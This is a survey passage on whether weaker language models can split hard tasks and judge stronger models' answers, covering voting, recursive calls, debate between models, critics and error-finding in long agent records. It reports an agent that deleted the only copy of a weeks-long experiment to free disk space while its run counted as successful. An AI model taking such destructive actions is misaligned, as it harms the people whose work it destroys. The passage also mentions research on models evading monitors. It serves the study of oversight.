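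Three copies over three rounds produce nine answers, so the fair comparison is a majority vote among nine separate answers from the same model. The table shows the average accuracy of the 23 models on four tasks with 100 questions each.

| Task | One answer | Discussion | Vote among nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| School word problems | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
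| Exam questions | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Discussion was better than a single answer on three of the tasks, but no better than voting on any of them. On common-sense questions, voting was ahead by 2.3 points, and the other differences were small enough to be due to chance. Discussion also took 3.4 times as many tokens, mainly because every copy has to read what the others wrote.

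If every model had a 70 percent chance of getting each exam question right, and its errors were independent, a vote over nine answers should have scored at least 90 percent. The actual gain was only 7 points. This suggests that on many questions a model gave the same wrong answer most of the time, which more tries can't fix.

Combining different models might help more, since they may make different mistakes. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three different models. The teams scored 88.4 percent after discussion, while voting among nine separate answers from the same models scored 89.4 percent. In 19 cases, a team of weak or middling models beat its best member by at least 10 points after discussion. In those cases, voting without discussion gained even more, an average of 16.4 points compared with 13.5 for discussion.

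All these questions were short, but the discussions could become too long. With seven copies of Qwen3.5-27B, the transcripts filled the context window the researchers had set, and on three tasks at least 93 percent of the final answers were empty. Such failures in five models made discussion at first seem 1.8 points worse than voting. After the researchers enlarged the window and reran the affected tests, the difference was less than 0.1 points.

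### Letting the model choose the split

In most of these experiments, a person decided how to divide the work. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) leaves that decision to the model. A programming environment stores the long input outside the model's context window, and the main call receives only basic facts about it, such as its length and first few lines. The model then writes code to search the text, cut it into pieces, send pieces to further calls and combine the results. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) gives a more general definition, in which any call can open another to solve a subproblem and receives only the result.

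The table shows results for two models. "Code only" means the model could write programs to search the text but couldn't make further calls. When GPT-5 was the main model, the further calls went to the cheaper GPT-5 mini.

| Task and input length in tokens | GPT-5, one call | GPT-5, code only | GPT-5, code and calls | Qwen3-Coder-480B, one call | Qwen3-Coder-480B, code only | Qwen3-Coder-480B, code and calls |
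|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about software, 23K–4.2M | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 20.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 |
| Research questions, 6M–11M | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 0.0 | 46.0 | 44.7 |
| Tallying, 131K | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 |
| Tallying pairs, 32K | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 |

The zeros for research questions only mean that the input didn't fit into one call. On the first two tasks, most of the gain came from code, which can find a few relevant passages without further calls. In the tallying tasks, a program can count the short texts described earlier but can't easily tell which category each belongs to, so GPT-5 did better when it could send them to GPT-5 mini for labelling.

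Further calls can also do harm. When Zhang and colleagues let calls make their own calls, up to three levels deep, GPT-5's score on the pairs task rose from 58 to 76 percent, but Qwen3-Coder's score on the simpler tallying task fell from 48 to 32 percent. Qwen3-Coder made more programming errors, and each extra level gave it more places to make them. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated some of the experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, also reports redundant calls, badly formatted answers and rapid growth in token use.

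### Who has to find the split

Many calls to a weak model can solve a problem that is too hard for one call if the problem splits into pieces that the model usually gets right and each piece needs only a little information from the others. The Tower of Hanoi meets both conditions because, even after half a million moves, a call needs to know only the current position and the last move. The search for the second-smallest number does too, because two numbers per chunk are enough. The hidden character task doesn't meet them under any split the researchers tried. Many calls also fail if one step is so hard that the model usually gives the same wrong answer, because voting then selects that answer. The same conditions apply to checking a long answer piece by piece.

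Someone still has to find a way to split the task that works, and in the clearest successes the weak model didn't do this. Meyerson and colleagues wrote the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi into every prompt. Eltahir and colleagues decided in advance how to group the chunks, and a 72-billion-parameter planner wrote the instructions for the number task.

There is some evidence that weak models can also break up a problem themselves. In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini propose its own ways to break up the multiplication of two large numbers, then vote on the proposals and the results. It solved every problem with five-digit numbers and about 95 percent of those with six-digit numbers. However, the model has probably seen many worked examples of multiplication.

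Training can also teach a small model to divide up the work. Qwen3-8B did poorly when Zhang and colleagues used it to run a recursive system, partly because it wasn't good enough at programming. They then trained it on about 1,000 examples of Qwen3-Coder-480B doing the same job on other tasks, and its scores rose by a median of 28 percent.

Even strong models don't always divide a problem well. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a set of problems with many interdependent parts. It solved 39 percent in one call, 51 percent when it could write code and make further calls, and 66 percent when the researchers added hints on how to break the problems up. On the maths problems, it solved 26 percent in one call but only 6 percent when it divided the work without hints. With the hints, it solved 32 percent.

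## Whether a weak model can judge an answer it could not have produced

Picking a good answer from many attempts requires a judge, as does deciding whether to trust a single answer from a strong model. A cheap model could judge millions of answers, but it often couldn't have written the ones that most need checking. An answer may be too difficult for the judge even if it is short enough to read whole.

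### When checking is easier than solving

You can factor 8,051 by hand by dividing it by each prime in turn. The first that divides it evenly is 83, the twenty-third prime, which gives 8,051 = 83 × 97. Anyone given this answer can check it with one multiplication, without knowing how to find factors. For a 40-digit product of two 20-digit primes, finding the primes by trial division takes more than 200 quadrillion divisions, while multiplying them takes 400 single-digit multiplications. Faster ways to factor exist, but every known method for ordinary computers still takes far more work than multiplying.

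It is easier to prove that a program is wrong than that it is right, because a single input that produces the wrong output is enough to prove it wrong. A weak judge may be able to trace what happens to that input. A correct output on one input doesn't prove that the program is right, since it could still fail on others.

A research proposal can't be checked this way. Consider a proposal to test whether an AI model gets better at evading a monitoring system when it can observe how the system behaves. The judge has to predict what the experiment will find, whether the result will matter and whether the method will work. This takes much of the knowledge needed to write a good proposal. Running the experiment would settle some of these questions, but only after the researchers had spent the time and money, and experts might still disagree about whether the result was important.

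### Judging with an answer key

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) measured how judging accuracy depends on model size, using 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Checking was about as easy as it can be, because each judge saw the correct answer along with the question and another model's solution. The judge had to say whether the solution was correct. Most judges did this twice, once with a limit of 10 tokens and once with up to 8,192 tokens for reasoning. The table gives the accuracy of nine of the judges over eight sets of maths, science and common-sense questions.

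| Judge | Parameters | Immediate verdict | Verdict after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | 43.2 | 65.5 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3B | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 86.8 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B | 67.9 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7B | 84.1 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3 | 4B | 87.6 | 87.8 |
| Qwen3 | 8B | 89.0 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3 | 14B | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| Phi-4 | 14B | 89.6 | 87.2 |

Larger models judge more accurately, but the gain is small above 4 billion parameters. When Qwen3 models give their verdicts immediately, accuracy rises by 20 points between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and by only 2 more points up to 14 billion.

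The scores look more impressive than they are because most of the solutions were correct. On the school word problems in GSM8K, the two models that wrote the solutions got 95 and 82 percent right, so a judge that accepted every solution would have scored 89 percent. The best judges scored higher on maths, at 92 to 97 percent.

Accuracy also depended on the task. The best judges scored only 76 to 80 percent on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text. With immediate verdicts, Qwen2.5-7B scored 96 percent on maths and 59 percent on common-sense questions. Laddha and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the common sense these questions require, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the judges were given the right option and only had to compare it with the one in the solution. On one of the common-sense sets, Qwen3-4B rose from 71 to 95 percent when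 it could reason first, so it seems to have needed more than 10 tokens to make the comparison.

A model that judges correctness well may still rate quality poorly. Phi-4 was the most accurate judge with an answer key, but it came ninth when the judges rated 80 conversations on a scale from 1 to 5. Its ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.21 with those of much larger models. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained to write a long chain of thought, reached 0.57.

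Instructions could mislead some judges even when they had the answer key. A prompt that asked for leniency lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 87 to 77 percent but hardly changed Qwen3 14B's. Laddha and colleagues describe judging without a reference answer as a separate, harder task, which they didn't test. That task is also more useful, because someone who already has the right answer doesn't need a strong model to supply it.

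### Debate between strong models

A judge without an answer key can get help from strong models. In a debate, two instances of a strong model argue for opposite answers and the judge picks one. This is meant to help the judge because exposing a false argument should be easier than defending it.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using nine tasks with 128 questions each and two possible answers per question. The debaters were Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. The researchers compared debate with having the judge answer alone and with consultancy, in which a single model argued for one answer and the judge asked it questions.

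In three of the tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. They could quote from it, and a tool confirmed that the quotations were genuine. Every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, did better with debate than when answering alone. But all the judges did better reading the article than following a debate about it, so on these tasks debate was a useful but imperfect way of passing on information.

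In five other tasks, including maths, logic and science questions, the judge had the same information as the debaters. On these, only GPT-3.5 did clearly better with debate than alone. Even if debate made no difference, a gap that large would appear about 4 percent of the time, and because four judges were tested, this is weak evidence. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference, while Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with debate. On the ninth task, which used images, debate made no clear difference.

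Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks, but the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy easy to beat. Kenton and colleagues also separately examined cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. Judges agreed with it about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In the corresponding debates, judges were much better at rejecting a wrong choice, though somewhat more likely to reject a right one.

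The judges may also have lacked practice. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judging a debate is unfamiliar to models, which learn mostly from questions with direct answers. They suggest training models to judge debates but didn't try it.

### A critic who may agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used newer models and a different kind of debate. A strong model wrote a solution and argued for it. A second instance of the same model, the critic, then said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge read all this and decided whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy condition, the judge read only the solution and its author's defence.

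The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. A program could check every solution, so the researchers knew which verdicts were right.

The judges were scored by macro-F1, the average of their F1 scores for recognising correct solutions and for recognising incorrect ones. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge accepts them all. Its accuracy is 70 percent, but its F1 is 0.82 for correct solutions and zero for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.41.

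The table's solving columns give the percentage of problems each model solves alone. The gain is the difference in macro-F1 points between debate and consultancy. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking in a reviewed set of correct verdicts.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Strong model solves | Judge solves | Gain from debate | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
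|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7 | 65.2 | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | 62.5 | 12.5 | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Grids | 60.5 | 28.8 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7 | 59.0 | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2 | 52.0 | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Gemini 3 Flash solved only one grid puzzle in eight, but it judged solutions to these puzzles much better with a critic's help. This is good evidence that a model can judge answers it usually couldn't have produced. In the three pairs that improved, the share of wrong solutions the judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of correct ones they rejected hardly changed.

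The gain depends partly on the judge's prompt. A simpler prompt reduced the first pair's gain from 14.0 points to 7.3, because it raised the judge's score without the critic.

In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and with its help the judge came within 3 points of the critic's own score. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better at this than the judge. All the strong models were better at checking solutions than at writing them, so being better at checking than writing didn't guarantee a gain.

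Elasky and colleagues add a second condition, that the judge must treat the critic's objection as a claim to test. The last column of the table supports this, since the two judges that didn't gain also checked less when a critic was present. But the critics paired with those two judges were also no better than the judges themselves. A judge can't gain by believing such a critic, so the weak critics could explain the lack of gain even without the drop in checking.

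### Two objections, one checked

Two examples in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) make a stronger case that checking matters. In the first, a program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The program treated the task as impossible only if s was less than n. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs, found nothing wrong and accepted the program.

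The critic pointed out that the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, which occurs when every other node is a child of the root. With three nodes, the whole tree counts as 3 and each of the two leaves as 1, so the smallest sum is 5. The program would accept n = 3 and s = 3, although no such tree exists. The judge confirmed the objection by working through this small case and rejected the program, without having to write a correct one itself.

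In the second example, the critic correctly told the judge, gpt-oss-20B, that a program failed when n was 0. The judge wrote out a table of checks in which the program had a special rule for n = 0, but the code contained no such rule. It then rejected the objection with high confidence, even though it had everything it needed to find the error.

In the pairs that gained, one comment from the critic produced about the same results as the full exchange. With all later speeches removed, the judges gave the same verdict 94 to 99 percent of the time. Kenton and colleagues had also found that cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference.

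### Claims that the judge has to know or believe

In most factual disputes, the judge has no small case to work through. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on 100 pairs of statements about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. The true statement was that the policy restricted an existing market, and the false one was that it focused on exploratory research.

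Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards. The table shows what percentage of the time people and six of the models chose correctly.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
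| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

People who heard a debate improved by 16 points, while those who heard from a single consultant went from 51 to 49 percent. Among the models, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were too large to put down to chance. The paper's title therefore overstates the contrast, since one model judge improved. The five larger models were also far more accurate than people both before and after the debate.

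The result for people is less impressive than the 16 points suggest. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic, which helps explain why the group began below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Someone who dropped a false belief and then guessed would do better. The percentages imply a group of 92, of whom 53 were right after the debate, and guessing would do at least that well about 9 percent of the time. In a larger pool, which included participants who later discussed the debate in groups, 61 percent were right after reading it. So debate probably helps people judge such claims, but they still get many wrong.

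The debate could improve the model judges' accuracy only a little because they already answered most questions correctly. Carro and colleagues therefore also tested the models with prompts that assigned them a true or a false belief about the topic. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13 percent before the debate to 8 percent after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4 to 20 percent. But the prompts told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave good reason to. A model that kept the false belief may have been following the first instruction rather than weighing the arguments badly.

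### Why the debate results differ

The two 2026 studies used the word "debate" for different procedures. In the code and grid experiments, the critic could agree with a solution. If the critic judges 85 of 100 solutions correctly and the judge alone gets 75 right, the judge can gain 10 points by copying the critic, without understanding its objections. In the debates about factual claims, both debaters were the same model and one always had to defend the false statement, so the judge could not gain accuracy by copying either one.

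Whether the judge can check a claim itself probably matters too. A judge can trace a failing input using only the code. When the articles were hidden, the quotation tool did part of the checking. A judge reading about supersonic aircraft has to rely on memory or on which argument sounds more plausible. If it already remembers the right answer, a skilful argument for the wrong one can only make its judgement worse.

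However, the judge also has to be strong enough to check the claim. The maths and logic questions in Kenton and colleagues' study were checkable, yet debate hardly helped, and gpt-oss-20B got a simple check wrong. In all three studies, some of the weakest judges, including Gemma 7B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, gained nothing or got worse.

Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters. But the gap in solving ability doesn't predict the results on code and grids. Gemini 3 Flash was 50 points behind its debater and gained 14, while gpt-oss-20B was 9 points behind and gained almost nothing. These judges worked on different tasks, so the comparison is rough. A better test would give the same judges both checkable and uncheckable claims, once with a critic that is free to agree and once with debaters who are assigned sides.

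### Comments in place of verdicts

A weak model might be useful even if it can't reliably judge whether an answer is correct. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answered a question, a weak model commented on the answer, and the strong model revised it. The comment could be as general as a reminder to check a boundary case, and the strong model decided what to do with it.

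Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, was the strong model and Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion, was the critic on GPQA Diamond (science questions) and IFEval (following instructions). On 60 AIME maths problems, Qwen3-8B was the strong model and Qwen3-1.7B was the critic. In the columns for 16 tries, a problem counts as solved if any of the 16 final answers is right.

| Test | Alone, one try | With comments, one try | Alone, 16 tries | With comments, 16 tries | With worst comment, 16 tries |
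|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5 | 52.0 | 83.8 | 90.4 | 83.3 |
| IFEval | 61.6 | 72.1 | 77.8 | 90.8 | 88.0 |
| AIME | 71.7 | 75.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 | not tested |

The comments seem to help on all three tests, but the comparison favours them because the strong model writes each answer twice when it gets comments. Some of the gain may come from the second attempt, since Jin and colleagues didn't test the strong model revising without comments or with its own. The gain on AIME is two problems out of 60.

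The last column is a rough check on how much the comments themselves contributed. For each problem, the researchers looked for a comment that had led the strong model to replace a right answer with a wrong one and, if they found one, attached it to all 16 answers. On IFEval, the score was still 10 points higher than without comments, so most of the gain there probably comes from rereading the instructions and trying again. On GPQA, these comments eliminated the gain, which is better evidence that the content of the comments mattered.

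The premise of the experiment is that a weak model can give useful comments on answers it couldn't label as right or wrong. Qwen3-1.7B was the weaker model at maths, solving 40 percent of the AIME problems by itself. But Jin and colleagues didn't measure how well their critics could label answers, so the results don't show that a model can comment usefully on answers it can't label.

They also used the comments to train the strong model, so that it would do better without them. Its IFEval score rose from 61.6 percent to a peak of 68.7 percent. In a separate run on science questions, a smaller model rose from 38.2 to 42.7 percent before falling back to 39.3. The training used only comments that led to a correct revised answer, so it required knowing the correct answers. The user also can't tell from a comment, even a helpful one, whether to accept the revised answer.

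### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether the general ability of leading models makes them good at comparing research proposals, using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test includes only pairs in which one researcher felt strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart.

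Even with such clear preferences, other researchers agreed only an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60 percent of the time. All the other models scored close enough to 50 percent that they could have been guessing. They included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of how well a model works on its own.

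With so few pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so the test can't rank the models reliably. It does show that strong performance on other tasks doesn't guarantee this kind of judgment. More thinking didn't reliably help. Fable 5 improved from 48 percent at low effort to 60 percent at maximum effort, but none of the other four models tested at different effort levels improved consistently.

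Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of the proposals changed the probability that a model gave to its preference by up to 25 points. They also found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. That score and its overall score imply that it agreed with the researchers on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. When the researchers removed the question, models did 17 points better on those 18 pairs. So part of the failure comes from applying the wrong standard, and a better prompt may fix that part.

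The human figure is also uncertain. The 77 percent is based on scores that often came from two different people, one for each proposal. Agreement was 83 percent when another researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 such pairs. A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal.

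The labels also don't show which proposals would have led to good research, only which ones researchers preferred. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six leading models read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed 415 experiments and ranked them by how worthwhile they seemed. A separate program then attempted every experiment, and three other models judged the results.

A model's top-ranked experiment matched the judges' top choice more often than a random pick would have. But the study found no clear evidence that this ranking worked better than taking the first experiment the model had written down. The final judges were also models, so even with the results available, deciding which experiments were worthwhile still depended on a model's judgment.

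## What length adds to the difficulty of judging

Most of the answers in these judging studies fit on a few pages. An agent, a model that carries out a task by itself by running commands and reading the results, can leave a far longer record. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project. It deleted the largest directory it could find and finished the job, and the run counted as a success. But the directory held the only copy of a long experiment, so the agent had destroyed weeks of computation.

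To catch this, a judge has to find one deletion among dozens of routine commands and work out what the directory contained, which may be clear only from a distant part of the record. Reading only the end isn't enough, because the last step looked correct by itself in 84 percent of the failed software and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues studied.

### Errors in long chains of thought

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 chains of thought from three reasoning models. The chains average 4,400 tokens, and the longest has about 13,000. Each is divided into an average of 16 sections, and human annotators marked the ones that contain errors. A judge reads the whole chain and lists the sections it considers wrong. The table gives percentages averaged over all the chains.

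| Judge | Share of wrong sections found | Share of flagged sections that were wrong | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 57.2 | 37.4 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.9 | 35.4 | 37.8 |
| GPT-4o | 36.5 | 32.5 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.2 | 28.9 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.7 | 28.0 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 30.1 | 28.6 | 26.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 26.6 | 27.3 | 24.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.0 | 19.6 | 18.6 |

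Even the best judge missed more than four in ten of the wrong sections, and most of the sections it flagged were fine. Larger Llama and Qwen models did better than smaller ones, but Llama gained less than 3 points from almost nine times as many parameters. GPT-4o mini beat GPT-4o by 7 points.

The judges' scores were markedly lower for chains of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than for chains of 1,000 to 3,000. All these lengths are far below the models' context windows. Longer chains probably come from harder problems, though, so length may not be the only cause.

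He and colleagues also tested process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution. These models evaluate a chain section by section, and their scores stayed steady as the chains got longer. Most scored lower overall than the ordinary judges. The best one had 7 billion parameters and an F1 of 29.2, higher than its 72-billion-parameter version (26.4) and Llama 3.1 70B.

### Records of agents' work

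Agents' records can be a hundred times as long as these chains of thought. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) contains 148 records in which annotators marked 841 errors. Records of agents researching questions on the web average 287,000 tokens, and those of an agent fixing software average 617,000. The judge must give the location and type of every error.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a location accuracy of 55 percent on the web research set and 24 percent on the software set. It got both location and type right only 18 and 5 percent of the time. The cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash had location accuracies of 37 and 6 percent. Both models lost 31 points between the two sets, which was 56 percent of Pro's score and 84 percent of Flash's. This is weak evidence that a cheaper judge loses proportionally more accuracy on longer inputs, because the sets also differ in the agent and the kind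 of work, and the software set has only about 30 records. Across the benchmark, the correlation between location accuracy and input length was −0.38.

Newer judges still struggle on much shorter records. Rahman and colleagues built the Traverse benchmark from their agent runs to test whether judges can find the first mistake in each run. Runs in its two main domains average about 30 steps. The best of six leading models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, found the first mistake in 27 percent of the failed software runs and 32 percent of the failed computer-use runs. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and accuracy fell further on longer runs.

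Some of that fall is arithmetic. A judge that picks a step at random is right 10 percent of the time in a 10-step run and 1 percent of the time in a 100-step run. Naming the exact step therefore gets harder with length even if the judge understands each step equally well. Six methods of locating errors all scored lower on the 1,140 long failed runs in *LongRCA Bench* (2026) than on an older benchmark, but the two benchmarks also contain different kinds of work, so length may not explain the whole difference.

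A small model can learn to judge much better. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a judge with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 agent runs with human labels for every step. They gave Gemini 3 Flash each run with its labels and had it write an explanation for every step. They first trained Scout to reproduce these explanations, then trained it further on judging with reinforcement learning.

Because most steps are correct, the researchers set the reward for judging a failed run in this second stage by multiplying the share of correct steps accepted by the share of wrong steps caught. A judge that approves everything therefore earns 1 × 0 = 0. If they had averaged the two shares, it would have earned (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 without finding a single mistake.

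Scout located mistakes better than the leading models, even in scientific work, which its training hadn't included. When it chose among several runs by the same agent, the success rate rose from 81.8 to 90.2 percent on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer use, and from 75.6 to 78.0 percent on software tasks. This is good evidence that size doesn't explain the poor results of general models. However, people first had to find the mistakes in the training runs, which may not be possible for work that people can't check.

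### Small judges on longer records

The widest comparison by judge size is *AgentProcessBench*, by Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), which tested 20 judges on 1,000 agent runs. Each judge labelled every step as helpful, neutral or wrong. The table shows how often judges identified the first wrong step, or correctly found that there was none. HotpotQA and GAIA involve looking up information, and τ²-Bench simulates customer service. The Qwen3 and Gemini models wrote a chain of thought.

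| Judge | HotpotQA (about 4 steps) | GAIA (about 7 steps) | τ²-Bench (about 14 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.4 | 27.6 | 40.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.6 | 31.2 | 47.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.0 | 30.8 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 60.4 | 36.8 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 64.8 | 46.4 | 61.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.4 | 65.2 | 63.6 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that smaller judges lose more accuracy on complex tasks, because their scores drop further between HotpotQA and GAIA. The Qwen3 models in the table fit this, but the Llama models don't, since the 70B model lost 29 points and the 8B model lost 22. The number of steps is also a poor guide to difficulty. Every judge in the table except Gemini did better on τ²-Bench than on GAIA, even though the GAIA runs are shorter.

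The share of successful runs also differs between the sets, from 64 percent in HotpotQA to 50 percent in τ²-Bench and 33 percent in GAIA. Successful runs contain few wrong steps, so a judge that approved everything would probably do best on HotpotQA and worst on GAIA. The Llama models' scores follow the same order and are all slightly below the share of successful runs, so these models may be detecting very few mistakes.

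Results for a Qwen judge with 7 billion parameters are also mixed. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) reports no clear relation between length and accuracy on one set of failed runs, but on another the judge had particular trouble finding the exact step in very long runs. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that runs in the first set have at most ten turns and those in the second average 52.

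Debates test whether a judge can relate passages that are far apart. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) had models rank the arguments in a debate by strength. They compared each ranking with one from a formula, which starts all arguments at the same strength, then raises those that other arguments support and lowers those that others attack. The formula was given a map of these relations, but the models had to infer them from the text.

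Four large models ranked the arguments in three acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men*. With worked examples in the prompt, their average rank correlation with the formula was 0.43 for the act with 11 arguments, 0.28 for the act with 33, and 0.33 for the act with 39. Reordering the arguments, without changing which ones support or attack which, lowered Llama 3 70B's correlation on the play from 0.35 to 0.17. The model evidently relied on the order of the conversation as well as its content.

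In a separate comparison of Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, the larger ones ranked arguments more accurately. Sanayei and colleagues report that the 8B model struggled with longer debates and often broke the required format. They don't break down its scores by debate length, so we can't tell whether longer debates reduced its accuracy more than that of the larger models.

Small judges can do badly even when the text is fairly short. Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025), in *Debatable Intelligence*, had 23 models rate 631 debate speeches of about 600 words (about 800 tokens) each, which 15 people had also rated. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters consistently agreed poorly with the human ratings. Larger models generally did better, although the reasoning model o3 did poorly. Because the speeches were so short, their length is unlikely to explain the small models'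 poor agreement.

### Length mistaken for quality or for error

Length itself may also bias a judge. Earlier studies found that model judges prefer longer answers even when those answers are no better. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, found the opposite bias in judges of translations. They started with one or two sentences of a professionally edited translation and added the next passages one at a time, up to five. All the passages were correct, so the score should have stayed the same.

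Adding four correct passages to a one-passage text lowered the scores that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave by 1.8 to 8.5 points out of 100, depending on the language. A minor error lowers a score by 4 points, so the largest drop was about equal to the penalty for two minor errors. None of the texts exceeded 500 tokens. A judge that occasionally reports nonexistent errors would produce this pattern, since longer texts give it more opportunities to do so.

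Whether a judge favours long or short texts probably depends on how it scores them. Counting errors puts long texts at a disadvantage, while scoring on a general impression of quality may favour them because they seem more thorough.

Using a larger model didn't remove the bias toward shorter translations. Zhang and colleagues compared three sizes of MetricX, a model trained to score translations, on pairs of equally good translations of the same text. For translations out of English, the smallest version rated the shorter one better 51.6 percent of the time and the largest 54.7 percent. The researchers trace the bias to a shortage of long, error-free examples in the training data. Training MetricX to predict the number of errors relative to length reduced the bias.

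### False alarms in step-by-step checking

Checking one step at a time keeps each judgment short, but it multiplies the opportunities for a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of correct steps, and these errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of n correct steps is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

For 200 steps, this is 87 percent. To hold the chance to 5 percent, the false-alarm rate f must satisfy (1 − f)²⁰⁰ = 0.95, so

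f = 1 − 0.95^(1/200) ≈ 0.026 percent,

or one false alarm in about 3,900 correct steps.

| Correct steps | Chance of a false alarm at 1% per step | Rate per step that holds the chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.51% |
| 50 | 39% | 0.10% |
| 200 | 87% | 0.026% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 0.005% |

In practice, false alarms may cluster in runs that confuse the judge, so that fewer runs would contain a false alarm. But if they are spread out as the formula assumes, a flag is only weak evidence of a mistake. Suppose there are 1,000 runs of 200 steps each, and 100 of them contain one wrong step, which the judge catches 80 percent of the time. The judge flags 97 of the faulty runs and 779 of the 900 correct ones. Only 11 percent of the flagged runs contain a mistake, barely more than the 10 percent of all runs that do.

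Acting on such flags can do harm. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a rule for deciding when a model should retry a flagged answer. Let R be the share of flagged wrong answers that a retry corrects, D the share of flagged right answers that it spoils, and π the share of flagged answers that are really wrong. A retry helps on average if πR is greater than (1 − π)D, which means

π > D / (R + D).

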